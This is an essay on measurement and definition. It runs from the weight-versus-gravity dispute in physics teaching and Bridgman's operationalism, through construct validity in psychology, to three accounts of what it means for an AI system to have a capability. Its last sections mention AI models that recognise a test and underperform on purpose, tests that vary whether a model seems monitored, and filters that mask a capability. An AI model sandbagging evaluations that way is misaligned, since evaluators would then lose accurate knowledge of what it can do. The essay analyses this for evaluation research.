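Galili and Tseitlin share the demand that every physical concept have a measuring procedure, but this does not favour the scale reading over gravity, because both have one. Smith's worry about objects that nobody is weighing counts against defining weight by a procedure, but not against the elastic definition, since a book presses on a table whether or not there is a scale between them. Koks's argument about what people feel and Tarara's about what makes things fall do bear on the choice of force. They support having a name for each force, but give little reason to call either one "weight".

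### Magnetic boots

Galili and Tseitlin's view that magnetic boots cannot give an astronaut weight is hard to reconcile with their own definitions. Suppose the magnets pull the boots towards a steel floor with 200 newtons, and a thin spring scale between them shows this force. The scale is properly calibrated and the astronaut is standing still, so this looks like a standard weighing. The boots also press on their support with 200 newtons, which is the force that the elastic definition refers to. Both definitions seem to give the astronaut a weight, yet they say "the whole body remains weightless".

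They might reply that the scale is in the wrong place. The magnets pull on the boots, not the feet, so a scale inside the boots, under the astronaut's soles, would read zero. The astronaut would then weigh nothing, but the boots would still weigh 200 newtons. This reply would be harder for Koks, whose rule is to take the highest reading when the scale could go in several positions.

Galili and Tseitlin's actual reason is that weight compresses the whole body. *Gravity, Acceleration, and Weight*, a text on artificial gravity, explains why magnets cannot produce this. A body's apparent weight equals its mass times the part of its acceleration not due to gravity, and points in the opposite direction to that part. An astronaut in orbit has no such acceleration, even in magnetic boots, because the pull of the magnets and the push of the floor cancel. The apparent weight is therefore zero whatever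 the scale under the boots reads.

So theory does overrule a reading here, even though the spring works and nobody has misread the dial. Galili and Tseitlin reject the 200 newtons because they believe weight affects all the matter in a body. They could try to build this into the procedure by releasing a coin before each weighing and accepting the reading only if the coin falls to the floor. In orbit the coin floats, so the reading under the boots would not count. But they would have to choose a coin that magnets do not attract, and their reason for choosing it would again be a theory of what weight is.

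This is reasonable. Someone who leans on the sink while standing on a bathroom scale gets a low reading, and everyone knows to ignore it. But it means that "the result of standard weighing" cannot be a complete definition, because the word "standard" depends on a judgement about which forces count. Galili and Tseitlin can accept that, since they want a theoretical definition alongside the operational one. However, their elastic definition does not fill that role well, because it fails at the same point. Bartlett's definition does better, because the free-fall acceleration is zero in the frame of the station, so the astronaut and the boots both weigh nothing.

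### What the classroom studies measured

According to Galili and Tseitlin, schools usually define weight by weighing in elementary school and by gravity in middle school, then add the distinction between true and apparent weight in high school. Galili and Kaplan (1996), in *Students' Operations with the Weight Concept*, found that most advanced placement students had a poor grasp of both concepts. They suggested that an operational definition might work better.

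Many of pupils' mistakes are about gravity, however they define weight. Among Bar's 14-year-olds, 90 percent said that gravity acts on an object falling from a table, 63 percent that it acts in a falling lift, and 50 percent that it acts on an object falling to the moon's surface. Only 12 percent said that it acts on an astronaut in orbit, though Bar gives this figure as 37 percent elsewhere in the paper. About half also said that the astronaut has weight. So even if the higher figure is right, at least one pupil in eight must have said that the astronaut has weight but not that gravity acts on the astronaut, which is wrong by both definitions.

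Two studies compared ways of teaching. Stein and Galili (2015), in *The Impact Of An Operational Definition Of The Weight Concept*, tested 141 ninth-graders after lessons based on the operational definition, and gave the same written questionnaire, with open questions, to 91 high school students on an advanced course. The ninth-graders showed the better understanding, although the other students were older and had studied gravitation at a higher level. But the ninth-graders' lessons had used a range of situations chosen to help them distinguish weight from gravitational force, and the questionnaire tested that distinction. Students who have learned the gravitational definition would not make this distinction, because that definition equates weight with gravitational force.

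*Teaching Weight-Gravity and Gravitation in Middle School* (2016) describes a better comparison, with 486 ninth-graders in three groups. One group had lessons based on the gravitational definition, and the other two had either a simpler or an extended version of lessons based on the operational definition. The study assessed the pupils by questionnaire and interview. With the operational lessons, significantly fewer pupils believed that space causes weightlessness, that a body's weight never changes, or that heavier objects fall faster.

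The last of these results is the most informative, because whether heavier objects fall faster does not depend on how weight is defined. The scoring could therefore hardly have favoured the operational groups here. But for the same reason, it is hard to see how a new definition alone could have corrected the mistake. Extra practice with falling bodies seems a likelier explanation.

The scoring matters more for questions like Bar's, which were written as groundwork for a teaching experiment. Four of the eight ask whether a falling or orbiting body has weight and whether gravity acts on it. The right answer to both is yes under the gravitational definition, while the scale definition changes the answer about weight to no. A teacher who marked by the scale definition would fail a pupil on all four questions for using "weight" as OpenStax does. Marking only the answers about weight would be no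 better, since a pupil who thinks that gravity stops at the top of the atmosphere will also say that the astronaut is weightless. A fair marker would accept either answer about weight but require pupils to say that gravity acts on the body.

Bar reports that two teaching methods based on the scale definition reduced the misconceptions, some of which vanished. This is some evidence that the definition helps, because both methods used it. But new lessons of any kind may help, and the researchers who ran these comparisons all favour the definition that did well.

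Gurel and Acar (2003), in *Research into Students Views About Basic Physics Principles*, doubt that terminology is the main problem. Students readily see that things in a falling lift appear weightless, but they find it hard to see that a spacecraft in orbit is also falling. Gurel and Acar propose discussing what happens when a falling body starts out with a sideways velocity. A teacher can do this with either definition of weight.

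The study of 486 pupils could have settled the matter if it had included a group that had the new lessons but kept "weight" as the name for the pull of gravity. All the groups could then have answered questions that avoid the word, such as what a scale under an astronaut would read and why. The closest to this so far is a course that concentrated on the physics and was open about the two meanings of "weight". Its students made large gains and enjoyed learning that even experts disagree about how to use the word.

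## Operationalism: the view that a concept is its measurement

Percy Bridgman, the physicist who gave operationalism its best-known statement, had good reason to think about instruments that stop working. At Harvard he put materials under pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone had produced before, work that won him the Nobel Prize in 1946. The philosopher Hasok Chang explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Operationalism* (2009) that every known pressure gauge broke down in this range. To know how high the pressure in his apparatus was, Bridgman had to devise a series of new measures, each for higher pressures than the last.

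Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity, which Bridgman unexpectedly had to teach in 1914, raised a similar problem about time. Anyone can judge whether two events in the same place happen together, but events far apart require a further procedure. Einstein proposed sending a flash of light from each event to the midpoint between them. If the flashes arrive together, the events were simultaneous.

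Whether two events are simultaneous depends on how the observer is moving. Suppose lightning strikes both ends of a moving train, and the two flashes reach a person on the embankment, midway between the strikes, at the same moment. A passenger in the middle of the train is moving towards the front flash and away from the rear one, so the front flash reaches the passenger first. Because light travels at the same speed for both observers, the strikes were simultaneous for the person on the embankment but not for the passenger.

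Bridgman (1927), in *The Logic of Modern Physics*, argues that physicists should have been ready for special relativity. They had treated simultaneity as a property of the two events alone because they had never asked how anyone establishes it. Had they asked, they would have seen that an observer has to take part, and would have allowed that the observer's motion might matter. Bridgman's remedy is to define every concept by a procedure, so that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Newton's absolute time, which flows evenly whatever happens in the world, does not meet this standard. Every clock compares one process with another, so no operation measures absolute time, and Bridgman concludes that the term has no meaning.

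### Two ways to measure a length

Bridgman's main example is length. To measure the side of a building plot, someone lays a rod along it, marks where the rod ends, moves the rod to start at the mark, and counts how many times they repeat this. The rod must be at a standard temperature and must not be a magnet. Bridgman thought a full account of such precautions would fill a large treatise.

Another way to measure a distance is to time a flash of light to a reflector and back, then multiply half that time by the speed of light. Nobody can lay a rod between the Earth and the moon, but a flash makes the round trip in about 2.56 seconds, which gives a distance of roughly 384,000 kilometres. Unlike the rod method, this method assumes that light travels in a straight line at a constant speed. Bridgman compared a rod with a surveyor's instrument that measures angles between beams of light. Hofer-Szabó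 (2025), in *Operational equivalence and causal structure*, restates the comparison with light signals. Both versions lead to the conclusion that two procedures make two concepts, which strictly ought to have two names.

Over 150 metres, anyone can try both methods and find that they agree. Bridgman accepts this as only a practical reason to use the single word "length" for both. The agreement means that nobody has yet detected a difference with the available instruments, but it does not show that both methods measure the same thing.

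Procedures that agree in everyday conditions can disagree elsewhere. A passenger who measures a 10-metre tram with a metre stick gets 10 metres however fast the tram is going. People on the ground can use Einstein's procedure instead. They station observers with synchronised clocks along the track, find the two who are level with the front and the back of the tram at the same moment, and measure the distance between them. The result is

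L = L₀ √(1 − v²/c²)

where L₀ is the length that the passenger finds, v is the tram's speed and c is the speed of light. At 15 metres per second, the people on the ground get a result that is shorter by about a ten-thousandth of the width of an atom. At 80 percent of the speed of light, they get 6 metres. Someone whose experience was limited to trams would have had every reason to think that the two procedures measured the same thing.

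Bridgman was also uneasy about quantities that physicists can reach only through a theory. In his day they put the diameter of the electron at about 10⁻¹³ centimetres, a figure they got by solving equations from the theory of electromagnetism. They could not test whether those equations hold at so small a scale, because the only lengths they had at that scale came from the equations. Chang thinks that this concern explains much of what Bridgman wrote. Each quantity that people can measure independently gives them another way to test a theory. For example, a technician can check the law connecting voltage, current and resistance by measuring all three separately, but not by calculating the resistance from the law, because the figures are then bound to fit.

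### Objections and replies

L. J. Russell published an objection in 1928 that the psychologist Christopher Green considers decisive. Green (1992), in *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*, and again Green, in *Operationism again*, a reply to a defender of Bridgman, explain it roughly as follows:

1. A concept is nothing more than the operations that measure it.
2. Measuring with a ruler and measuring by triangulation are different operations, so they define different concepts.
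3. Measuring with one ruler and measuring with another are also different operations, and so are measurements with the same ruler at two different times.
4. Therefore every single act of measurement defines a concept of its own.

If operationalism is right, two people who measure a table by different methods and both get 2 metres have not confirmed each other's result. They have measured different quantities and got the same number, as happens when a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure round the chest both read 37.

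Bridgman can reject the third step by replying that an operation is a kind of procedure, and that experience shows it makes no difference which of two good rulers someone uses. This is a fair reply, since one can discover that two rulers give the same figure for the same table without assuming that there is some further thing called its length. But Bridgman now counts two procedures as one because their results agree, and by that rule measuring with a ruler and measuring with a light signal also count as one wherever both work. This changes his view, because the concept is no longer synonymous with a set of operations.

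The philosopher Carl Hempel complained in 1966 that a separate concept for each procedure would break science into fragments, when its aim is a simple and unified account. Bridgman thought that scientists have to demonstrate unity rather than assume it, and his caution seems sensible in some cases. For example, physicists can measure the polarisation of a photon, a particle of light, by putting a polarising filter in front of a detector, or by using a crystal to split the light into two beams and putting the detector in one of them. Both methods give the same statistics for light in any state, and physicists normally say that they measure one quantity. But nobody can use both on the same photon to check whether they would agree case by case. Hofer-Szabó therefore keeps the two quantities apart. He shows that two sets of measurements with matching statistics can require very different accounts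 of the underlying causes, depending on which measurements can take place together.

Another objection is that a test cannot be wrong about something it defines. A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. If that is defined as whatever the test measures, the test is valid regardless of the data. Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, applies this argument to intelligence. Psychologists define a person's "true score" on a test as the average they would get over endless repetitions, with their memory of the test wiped each time. If intelligence is the true score on an IQ test, then IQ tests measure intelligence by definition. The same reasoning makes every other test valid for its own construct, so measuring people's heads with a tape measure would be a perfect test of intelligence defined as head size.

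An operationalist can reject a result if the examiner didn't follow the procedure, for example by adding up the marks wrongly or allowing ten extra minutes. The operationalist can also stop asking whether a test is valid and ask only what its scores predict. This position is consistent, but it gives no reason to call the scores "intelligence". People already use that word in many other ways, and readers who are told that a child has low intelligence will take it to mean more than a low score.

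Strict operationalism also makes it hard to explain how a test could be improved. Improving a measurement normally means measuring the same thing better, but if a new procedure defines a new concept, it measures something else. A digital watch would then be no better than a spring-driven one at telling the time. Contributors to a 1945 symposium in *Psychological Review* were asked about this problem, and Green tabulates their answers. Bridgman replied that an operational definition is only the start of a process of spiral approximation. The philosopher Herbert Feigl called it the start of a "long labor of adjustment and redefinition". Both answers sound right, but the strict view leaves nothing for successive definitions to approximate.

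A better reply is that two digital watches agree more closely with each other than two spring-driven ones do, which anyone can check without a theory of time. Agreement isn't enough, since two watches with the same fault will also agree. Physicists can also prefer the clocks that make the laws of motion simple. This is a good standard for improving clocks, but it comes from the laws, so physicists can no longer use "time" to mean the reading of any particular clock.

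Bridgman requires scientists to specify the operations behind a concept uniquely. He also holds that no detail is irrelevant until experiment has shown that it has no effect. He even asks whether it matters if someone with a metre stick jumps onto a moving tram from behind or lets it pick them up from in front. Such details are endless, so nobody can ever finish defining a concept. Bridgman's answer is to list the conditions known to matter and add others as measurements become more precise. Laboratories do work like this, but on the strict view, adding a condition changes the concept. A physicist who discovered that the rod's temperature matters would have learned nothing about length and would only have replaced one concept of length with another. Experience alone can't supply the list either, as the example of the scale under the magnetic boots showed.

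### The modest reading

Bridgman himself gave up the strict view. By 1938 he had admitted that his sentence about concepts and operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". At a symposium in 1953 he said he had created a Frankenstein, and he hated the word "operationalism" because it suggested a dogma. He preferred to speak of an attitude.

Bridgman accused Einstein of abandoning, in general relativity, his own best insight, because the theory's central concepts seemed to Bridgman too far from anything a physicist does. Einstein answered that a physical theory does not need a separate test for each of its assertions. Bridgman himself accepted useful concepts that no instrument measures directly, such as the stress inside a solid bar, provided that calculations connect them with some measurement. He widened the idea of an operation to include these calculations, which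 he called "paper-and-pencil" operations. The physicist Henry Margenau pointed out that if calculations count as operations, almost any concept in physics qualifies, and if only laboratory procedures count, physics loses concepts that it needs.

Chang favours a more modest use of operational definitions and quotes the philosopher Uljana Feest, who has studied how psychologists used them. In Feest's view, a scientist who gave an operational definition was "partially and temporarily" saying how they would use a word, by naming observations they took as signs of what they were studying. Such a definition is a research tool that the scientist can revise.

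An experiment by the psychologist Edward Tolman in the 1930s shows the difference. Tolman measured a rat's demand for food by how often it crossed an electrified grid to get it. Green reports that crossings rose until the rats had gone 48 hours without food, stayed about the same until 96 hours, and then fell. If the crossings define hunger, a rat becomes less hungry after four days of starvation. On the modest reading, the crossings are a sign of hunger that fails when the rat is too weak to run, so the experimenter should look for another sign.

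Green objects that the crossings are then an indirect measurement of hunger, not a definition of it, and that scientists made indirect measurements long before Bridgman. Green is right that "definition" is a misleading word for this. But even on the modest reading, scientists have to say what observations would lead them to apply a word. When they extend the word to new conditions, as Bridgman did with pressure, they also have to say how the new use connects to the old one. People often neglect both requirements. Chang points out that the connection need not be another measurement. People knew how to make iron hotter before they could measure its temperature.

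### Intelligence as what the tests test

Psychologists took to Bridgman's idea more eagerly than physicists did, and one of them had come close to it four years before his book appeared. The US Army had tested large numbers of recruits during the First World War, and the results suggested that the average American had a "mental age" of about fourteen. The public was alarmed. Lippmann (1922), in *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, warned readers not to think of an intelligence test as a measure like a foot rule or a pair of scales, because people have learned to isolate length and weight. (Weight was a less secure example than he supposed.)

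In the magazine article *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, the Harvard psychologist Boring (1923) wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test." He called this a narrow definition and a place to start, and he expected to extend it after more observation. He used it mainly to reassure people that an average mental age of fourteen means only that scores on these tests stop rising at about that age. Skill and knowledge, which the tests do not cover, presumably keep growing throughout adult life. Some competent army surgeons had scored poorly, and nobody doubted their value.

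This is operational definition at its most useful, because it stops people from reading more into a score than the test measures. But Boring did not keep to this definition. Later in the article he says that no test measures pure intelligence, because every test also draws on some special ability such as arithmetic. He treats intelligence as a common factor behind many different performances, rather like the power of an engine that can drive various machines. If a test defined what it measured, it would be a pure test of that thing, so Boring already had in mind something that the tests measure imperfectly.

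His student Stanley Smith Stevens went further. In two papers of 1935, Stevens called on psychologists to define all their concepts by public, repeatable operations, and promised a "revolution that will put an end to the possibility of revolutions". He later explained that observers who disagree can turn to simpler questions. If they cannot agree whether a man is angry, they can ask whether he is violent, then whether his movements are sudden, and finally whether he moved at all. Bridgman disliked this approach because he thought that each scientist has to perform and check operations for himself, which makes science private in the end. By 1936 he wanted nothing more to do with Stevens, though he did not say so publicly.

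It made little difference to the movement. Verhaegh's *Psychological operationisms at Harvard* quotes the psychologist Sigmund Koch's recollection that within a few years nearly everyone in the field was some kind of operationist. Textbooks still tell students to define their variables operationally, although few psychologists now believe that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it. Of about twenty research methods textbooks that Green took from library shelves, all but one treated operational definitions as central to good science, and seventeen contained little or nothing about the problems with them.

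### Cronbach and Meehl's network

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave psychologists a theory of how to use tests as evidence of traits that no single procedure defines. An employer who uses a test with wooden blocks to choose workers does not care what the test measures, as long as the scores predict who will do the job well. Construct validation is necessary when someone interprets a test as a measure of an attribute that is not "operationally defined", such as anxiety or, in more recent work, a capability of an AI system.

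Their example is an imaginary test, X. Scores on X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect one.) If the tester only wants to predict sweating, that figure is enough. But if the tester says that X measures proneness to anxiety, it is reasonable to ask whether X measures academic ambition instead, since ambitious students might also sweat at the news.

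To find out, the tester works out what else should be true of anxious people. Their friends should rate them as tense, and in the example X has a correlation of 0.45 with such ratings. They should think less clearly after a painful electric shock, and here the correlation is 0.55. X also has a correlation of 0.68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. Patients with an anxiety diagnosis have the highest average score, followed by depressed patients, people without a diagnosis and, last, people diagnosed as psychopaths. If X measured ambition, it should be related to students' social class and career plans, but it is related to neither. None of these results alone shows that X measures anxiety, but together they make ambition an unlikely explanation of the scores.

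Cronbach and Meehl call such a set of expected relations a nomological network, from the Greek word for law. Some of its laws relate observable things, such as sweating and test scores, to each other. Others relate a construct to an observation or to another construct. The construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so its definition comes from a theory, much like the nominal definitions in the weight dispute. A construct is admissible only if at least some of the laws around it involve observations. Two procedures can measure the same thing if the network connects them, even if nobody can ever use both on the same object. For example, physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and the temperature of a room because their theory connects the two.

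The network also allows psychologists to trust a test over the standard first used to check it. Alfred Binet's intelligence scale won acceptance because its results tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils. By 1955, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, psychologists looked for something that was holding the child back or misleading the teachers, rather than concluding that the test had failed. This answers the objection about improvement, provided that intelligence is more than either the teachers' opinion or the score.

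Evidence can sometimes limit how much of the variation in a test's scores the construct could explain. The square of the correlation between two measures gives the share of variation they have in common. Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test has a correlation of 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in the creativity test's scores is unrelated to creativity. If the same test has a correlation of 0.60 with success at laboratory puzzles that require some creativity, a tentative lower limit on creativity's share is 36 percent. Creativity would then account for between 36 and 84 percent.

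The weakness of this approach appears when a prediction fails. According to Cronbach and Meehl, the investigator can then conclude that the test does not measure the construct, that the theory is wrong, or that the experiment was flawed. An investigator who is fond of the test can always blame the theory, so Cronbach and Meehl insist that anyone who changes the theory check the new version against fresh data. People also have to agree on the network before they can agree on the evidence. If one psychologist means open attacks by "aggressiveness" and another includes hidden hostility, the same results can persuade the first that a test is invalid and the second that it is valid.

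Psychological theories are seldom precise enough to prevent such disputes. Borsboom says that what psychologists call a nomological network is usually "nomological sketchwork". Cronbach and Meehl concede much of this, writing that we will not know exactly what anxiety is until we know all the laws about it. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory*, an article in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, recommends moving away from networks and judging theories by how well they explain.

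### Attributes that cause scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, offer a much simpler account. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. A bathroom scale illustrates why the account requires causation. Tall people tend to be heavier, so the scale's readings are correlated with height, but nobody thinks the scale measures height. Someone who grew taller without gaining mass would get the same reading. In his thesis, Borsboom observes that if correlation were enough, every test would measure almost everything to some extent.

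On this account, validity is a fact about the world, and people can be wrong about it however good their evidence seems. If general intelligence does not exist, no IQ test is a valid measure of it, even if the scores predict school marks very well. An operationalist who defines intelligence by the test cannot raise this possibility. For Cronbach and Meehl, by contrast, the task is to state how far the evidence supports an interpretation.

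It is hard to find out whether the attribute exists. Borsboom complains that psychologists often claim to have shown that an attribute exists when they have only summarised their data, for instance by reporting that people's answers to test questions are correlated. It is better to work out what pattern the answers should show if a single attribute caused them, and then check for it. This tests the claim that the attribute exists, although even a good fit doesn't prove it.

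On their own, the two conditions also seem too weak. Tiredness exists and causes variation in scores on an arithmetic test, yet an arithmetic test is not a test of tiredness. How the attribute produces the score also matters, and Cronbach and Meehl advised watching people take the test to find out. If many students get mathematics questions wrong because they misread them, a low score may be a poor measure of their mathematical ability. One researcher who studied how people did the US Navy's Relative Movement Test, an aptitude test, found that it drew on two different abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

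## What it means for an AI system to have a capability

Suppose two AI systems take a test of 100 arithmetic problems, 20 at each of five levels of difficulty. System A solves every problem at the first three levels and none at the top two. System B solves 60 percent of the problems at every level. Both score 60 percent overall. Whether they are equally capable depends on what a capability is. AI researchers use three accounts of capability: performance on a stated test under stated conditions, a trait inferred from the answers with a statistical model, or a disposition to succeed at problems with certain features.

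### Performance on a stated test

In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer. Such promises were not fulfilled, and the US defence research agency DARPA, which paid for much of this work, needed a way to find out whether anyone was making progress. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) describes how, in the late 1980s, DARPA had researchers compete on a narrow problem with shared data, then scored their programs on data the programs had not seen. Modern benchmarks added a public ranking. On MNIST, a famous benchmark, programs identify handwritten digits in small images, and current methods get about 99.87 percent right.

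The case for equating a capability with performance is strongest for tasks like reading digits, where test scores let developers compare programs and predict their success rates without assuming a hidden property inside them. Two developers who disagree about what reading is can still agree on whose program read more digits, and a third can rerun the test. If the test problems are a random sample of the problems that matter, and nobody used them to build the program, the score also estimates the success rate on all problems of that kind. A score of 60 percent on 100 problems gives that rate to within about ten percentage points, and the same score on 10,000 problems gives it to within about one.

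Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, holds that what counts as an AI capability depends on the measuring operations and scales researchers choose. That sounds like Bridgman's early view, but Perrier also describes capability as something researchers infer indirectly from success on tasks. One can accept that the choice of test affects what researchers can say about a capability and still think there is more to the capability than the test.

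If the stated test is all 100 arithmetic problems, the performance account makes A and B equally capable. A defender of the account can reply that the problems at each difficulty level are also a test. A does better at three levels and B at two, and there may be no answer to which is more capable overall. Perrier allows that two systems may not fit on a single scale when each beats the other at some tasks. This is a good reply, but it depends on dividing the problems by difficulty rather than, for example, by the day of the week they were written. Dividing them by difficulty makes sense because difficulty probably affects whether a system succeeds, and that is already a small theory about the systems.

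Even the average rests on assumptions. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, trace it to classical test theory, in which an observed score φ is the sum of a true score θ and an error ε:

φ = θ + ε

Averaging the answers assumes that the error averages zero and is unrelated to the true score, and that every question is equally informative. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems violate the assumption about error, because a new wording or a changed setting can shift their results consistently in one direction. A defender can add the wording and settings to the stated conditions, but the result then holds only for that wording and those settings. The conditions should also include which system took the test. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said the company's team had used different models for different benchmarks when it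 presented Llama 4.

A more serious difficulty is that people seldom care only about the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, supports a prediction about new pictures drawn from the same source. Treating the score as a sign of progress on image classification in general requires further assumptions and evidence for them. For dangerous capabilities, even a prediction about new cases of the same kind is doubtful, since nobody can draw a random sample of the cyberattacks that people will attempt next year.

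### A trait inferred from the answers

Item response theory, which educational testers developed for human examinees, treats ability as a number that nobody observes. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that a system solves a problem is

p = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b))

where θ is now the system's ability and b is the problem's difficulty. A system whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50 percent chance. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73 percent, and two units raise it to 88 percent. To find the numbers, a researcher takes a table of which systems solved which problems and computes the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable. Only the difference between θ and b matters, so the zero point is arbitrary, as on the Celsius scale.

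Suppose earlier tests on many systems put the five levels of arithmetic at difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The best estimate of a system's ability is then the θ at which the expected number of right answers, the sum of p over all the problems, equals the actual number. The estimate doesn't depend on which problems the system solved. A and B each solved 60, so both get an ability of about 0.59. The table shows the percentages that the Rasch model predicts for a system of that ability.

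| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| System B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Rasch model, θ = 0.59 | 93 | 83 | 64 | 40 | 20 | 60 |

The predicted decline describes neither system. A careful statistician would notice this and try another model. A common extension gives each problem a second number, a, for how sharply success on it depends on ability:

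p = exp(aθ − b) / (1 + exp(aθ − b))

The ability estimate now weights each right answer by *a*, so systems with equal scores can get different abilities, as Jo and Wilson note. If *a* is 2 for problems at the top two levels and 1 for the rest, A has 60 points and B has 84, so B is rated more able. If *a* is 2 for the three easier levels and 1 for the top two, A has 120 points and B has 96, so A is rated more able.

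Jo and Wilson also describe models in which ability is a list of separate skills that a test-taker either has or lacks. Such a model fits A perfectly if the top two levels require a skill that A lacks, such as carrying digits, but it fits B much less well. So calling a capability a latent trait does not settle how the two systems compare until somebody chooses a model. Jo and Wilson consider none of these models best for every purpose, and ask evaluators to state which one they are using and why.

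*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) objects that the procedure is circular when b and θ come only from test results. A high b means that many systems failed the problem, and a high θ means that a system solved problems which others failed. Two problems with the same b may be hard for unrelated reasons, and a researcher can't learn from the model how to write a third that is equally hard.

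They also complain that one system's estimate depends on which other systems are in the data, although its capability surely does not. This is partly overstated. If the Rasch model is correct, adding more systems moves the zero point but not the true distances between abilities, and using the same reference problems each time can prevent that movement. The complaint has more force when systems differ in which problems they find hard, because no single order of difficulty then fits them all. The ADeLe Team, which promotes a rival method, makes the same complaint about the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, which adds new models and benchmarks to the calculation every few months.

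The meaning of θ is also in question. If θ only summarizes the answers, this account is a refined version of the performance account. If θ stands for something in the system that causes the answers, a good fit is some evidence that this cause exists but does not establish it, as Borsboom argued about intelligence.

### A disposition to succeed

A wine glass on a shelf is fragile, although nothing is happening to it, because it would break if someone struck it hard enough. Voudouris and colleagues think that capabilities are dispositions of this kind. They describe the behaviour of an AI system by the probability

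p(v | π, θ)

Here v is a type of behaviour (such as giving the right answer), π stands for features of the situation, and θ stands for whatever properties of the system affect the outcome. To measure a disposition, a researcher keeps the system fixed, varies π and records how the probability of v changes, which gives a curve rather than a single number.

The same formula covers capabilities and propensities. For a capability, π describes the demands of a task. In arithmetic these might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. For a propensity, π describes incentives, such as whether the user offers a moral justification for a request or whether anyone seems to be monitoring the conversation.

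The method has four steps. Researchers say exactly which system they are measuring, propose which features of the situation affect its behaviour, measure those features without looking at how well any system performs, and then vary them. The third step is meant to remove the circularity, because anyone can measure a feature such as the number of digits in a sum before a system attempts it.

Voudouris and colleagues explain the problem with an average score by imagining people who have no theory of heat and want to know the temperature of a cup of tea. They dip in some tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, and note whether each liquid passes a mark, whether the chocolate melts and who flinches. Five of the eight indicators respond, so they record the tea's temperature as 62.5 percent. Hotter tea would usually score higher, but the figure also depends on which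 indicators they happened to use.

On this account, A has a threshold between levels three and four. B has none, so its failures must come from something the levels don't measure, and the researcher should look for another feature of the problems or for a fault in B. The two curves also lead to different predictions. If a job requires correct answers to ten separate level-one problems, A will always finish it, and B will finish it about 0.6 percent of the time. If the job is one level-five problem, and someone can check the answer and let the system try three times, A will never solve it, while B will solve it 94 percent of the time, provided that its failures are independent. Someone worried about misuse would therefore worry more about B, which the average doesn't show.

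The ADeLe Team has drawn such curves for real systems. Its researchers defined 18 kinds of demand, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of various sciences, and wrote rubrics for rating how much of each a problem requires. They plotted the success of 15 language models, all old by now, against these ratings and used the profiles to predict how the models would do on unfamiliar tasks. Given one problem that GPT-4o solved and one that it failed, the method assigned the solved one the higher chance of success about 85 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For the model that was hardest to predict, the figure was 73 percent. An average score could not separate the two problems, since it gives every problem the same chance of success.

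Voudouris and colleagues admit that there is no mature theory of which features of a task matter to an AI system. Even if a researcher measures the situation well, v must also be the right behaviour to record. They propose, for example, to measure a system's propensity to give honest answers under pressure by recording whether it gives forbidden procedural advice, but a system can lie while refusing such a request or tell the truth while granting it.

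A second difficulty is that success rates depend on propensities as well as capabilities. A's score drops to zero at level four, perhaps because A cannot carry digits, or perhaps because it can but has stopped trying. The curve would look the same in both cases. Voudouris and colleagues call capabilities and propensities conceptually independent, which may be true, but a test of one has to hold the other constant. A researcher could give A different reasons to do well at level four. If its score rose, propensity had caused at least part of the failure. If the score stayed at zero, A might be incapable, or the researcher might not have found the right incentive.

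### Packed glasses and vanishing currents

Philosophers have long known that "it would break if someone struck it" does not quite define fragility. A glass packed in foam would survive the blow but still be fragile, because the packing masks the disposition without removing it.

Voudouris and colleagues use a similar case, a glass in a protective box, to explain why researchers have to say which system they are measuring. A content filter that blocks every answer about explosives works like the box. The model can still write instructions for making explosives, but the model and filter together will not deliver them. These statements don't conflict because they describe different systems. The filter restricts someone who uses the product through a website, but not someone who steals the model.

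A disposition can also disappear as soon as anyone tests it. A live wire is one from which current would flow if a conductor touched it. In 1994 the philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a live wire attached to a device that detects any approaching conductor and makes the wire dead at the moment of contact. The wire is live until then, even though no current would flow if a conductor touched it. David Lewis replied in 1997 that one should ask whether current would flow if a conductor touched the wire and the wire kept, for long enough, the inner property that makes it live. It would, so the wire counts as live. Lewis's revision doesn't help with the packed glass, which keeps its inner structure and still doesn't break when struck.

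A model that recognises a test and fails it on purpose is closer to the packed glass than to Martin's wire, because its internal parameters do not normally change between the question and the answer. Unlike the packing, however, what hides the capability is inside the model, where nobody can simply remove it. A service that passes every question about viruses to a weaker model would be a nearer match for the wire. A tester who asks about viruses learns nothing about the stronger model. Lewis's remedy, which here means keeping the stronger model in place and asking again, works well in this case.

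Martin's device can also make a dead wire live when something touches it. Similarly, a tester who puts worked solutions in the prompt, or trains the model further to bring out its best performance, may create the capability they then find.

The formula p(v | π, θ) handles such cases better than a simple "if" because π can include the foam, the filter or any sign that a test is under way. A masked capability appears as a curve that is low when the sign is present and high when it is absent. But if every test anyone can run contains the sign, nobody will see the high part. For tasks too dangerous to test, Voudouris and colleagues suggest measuring the system on harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating, as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. They concede that the main scientific challenge is to find features the harmless and dangerous tasks share.

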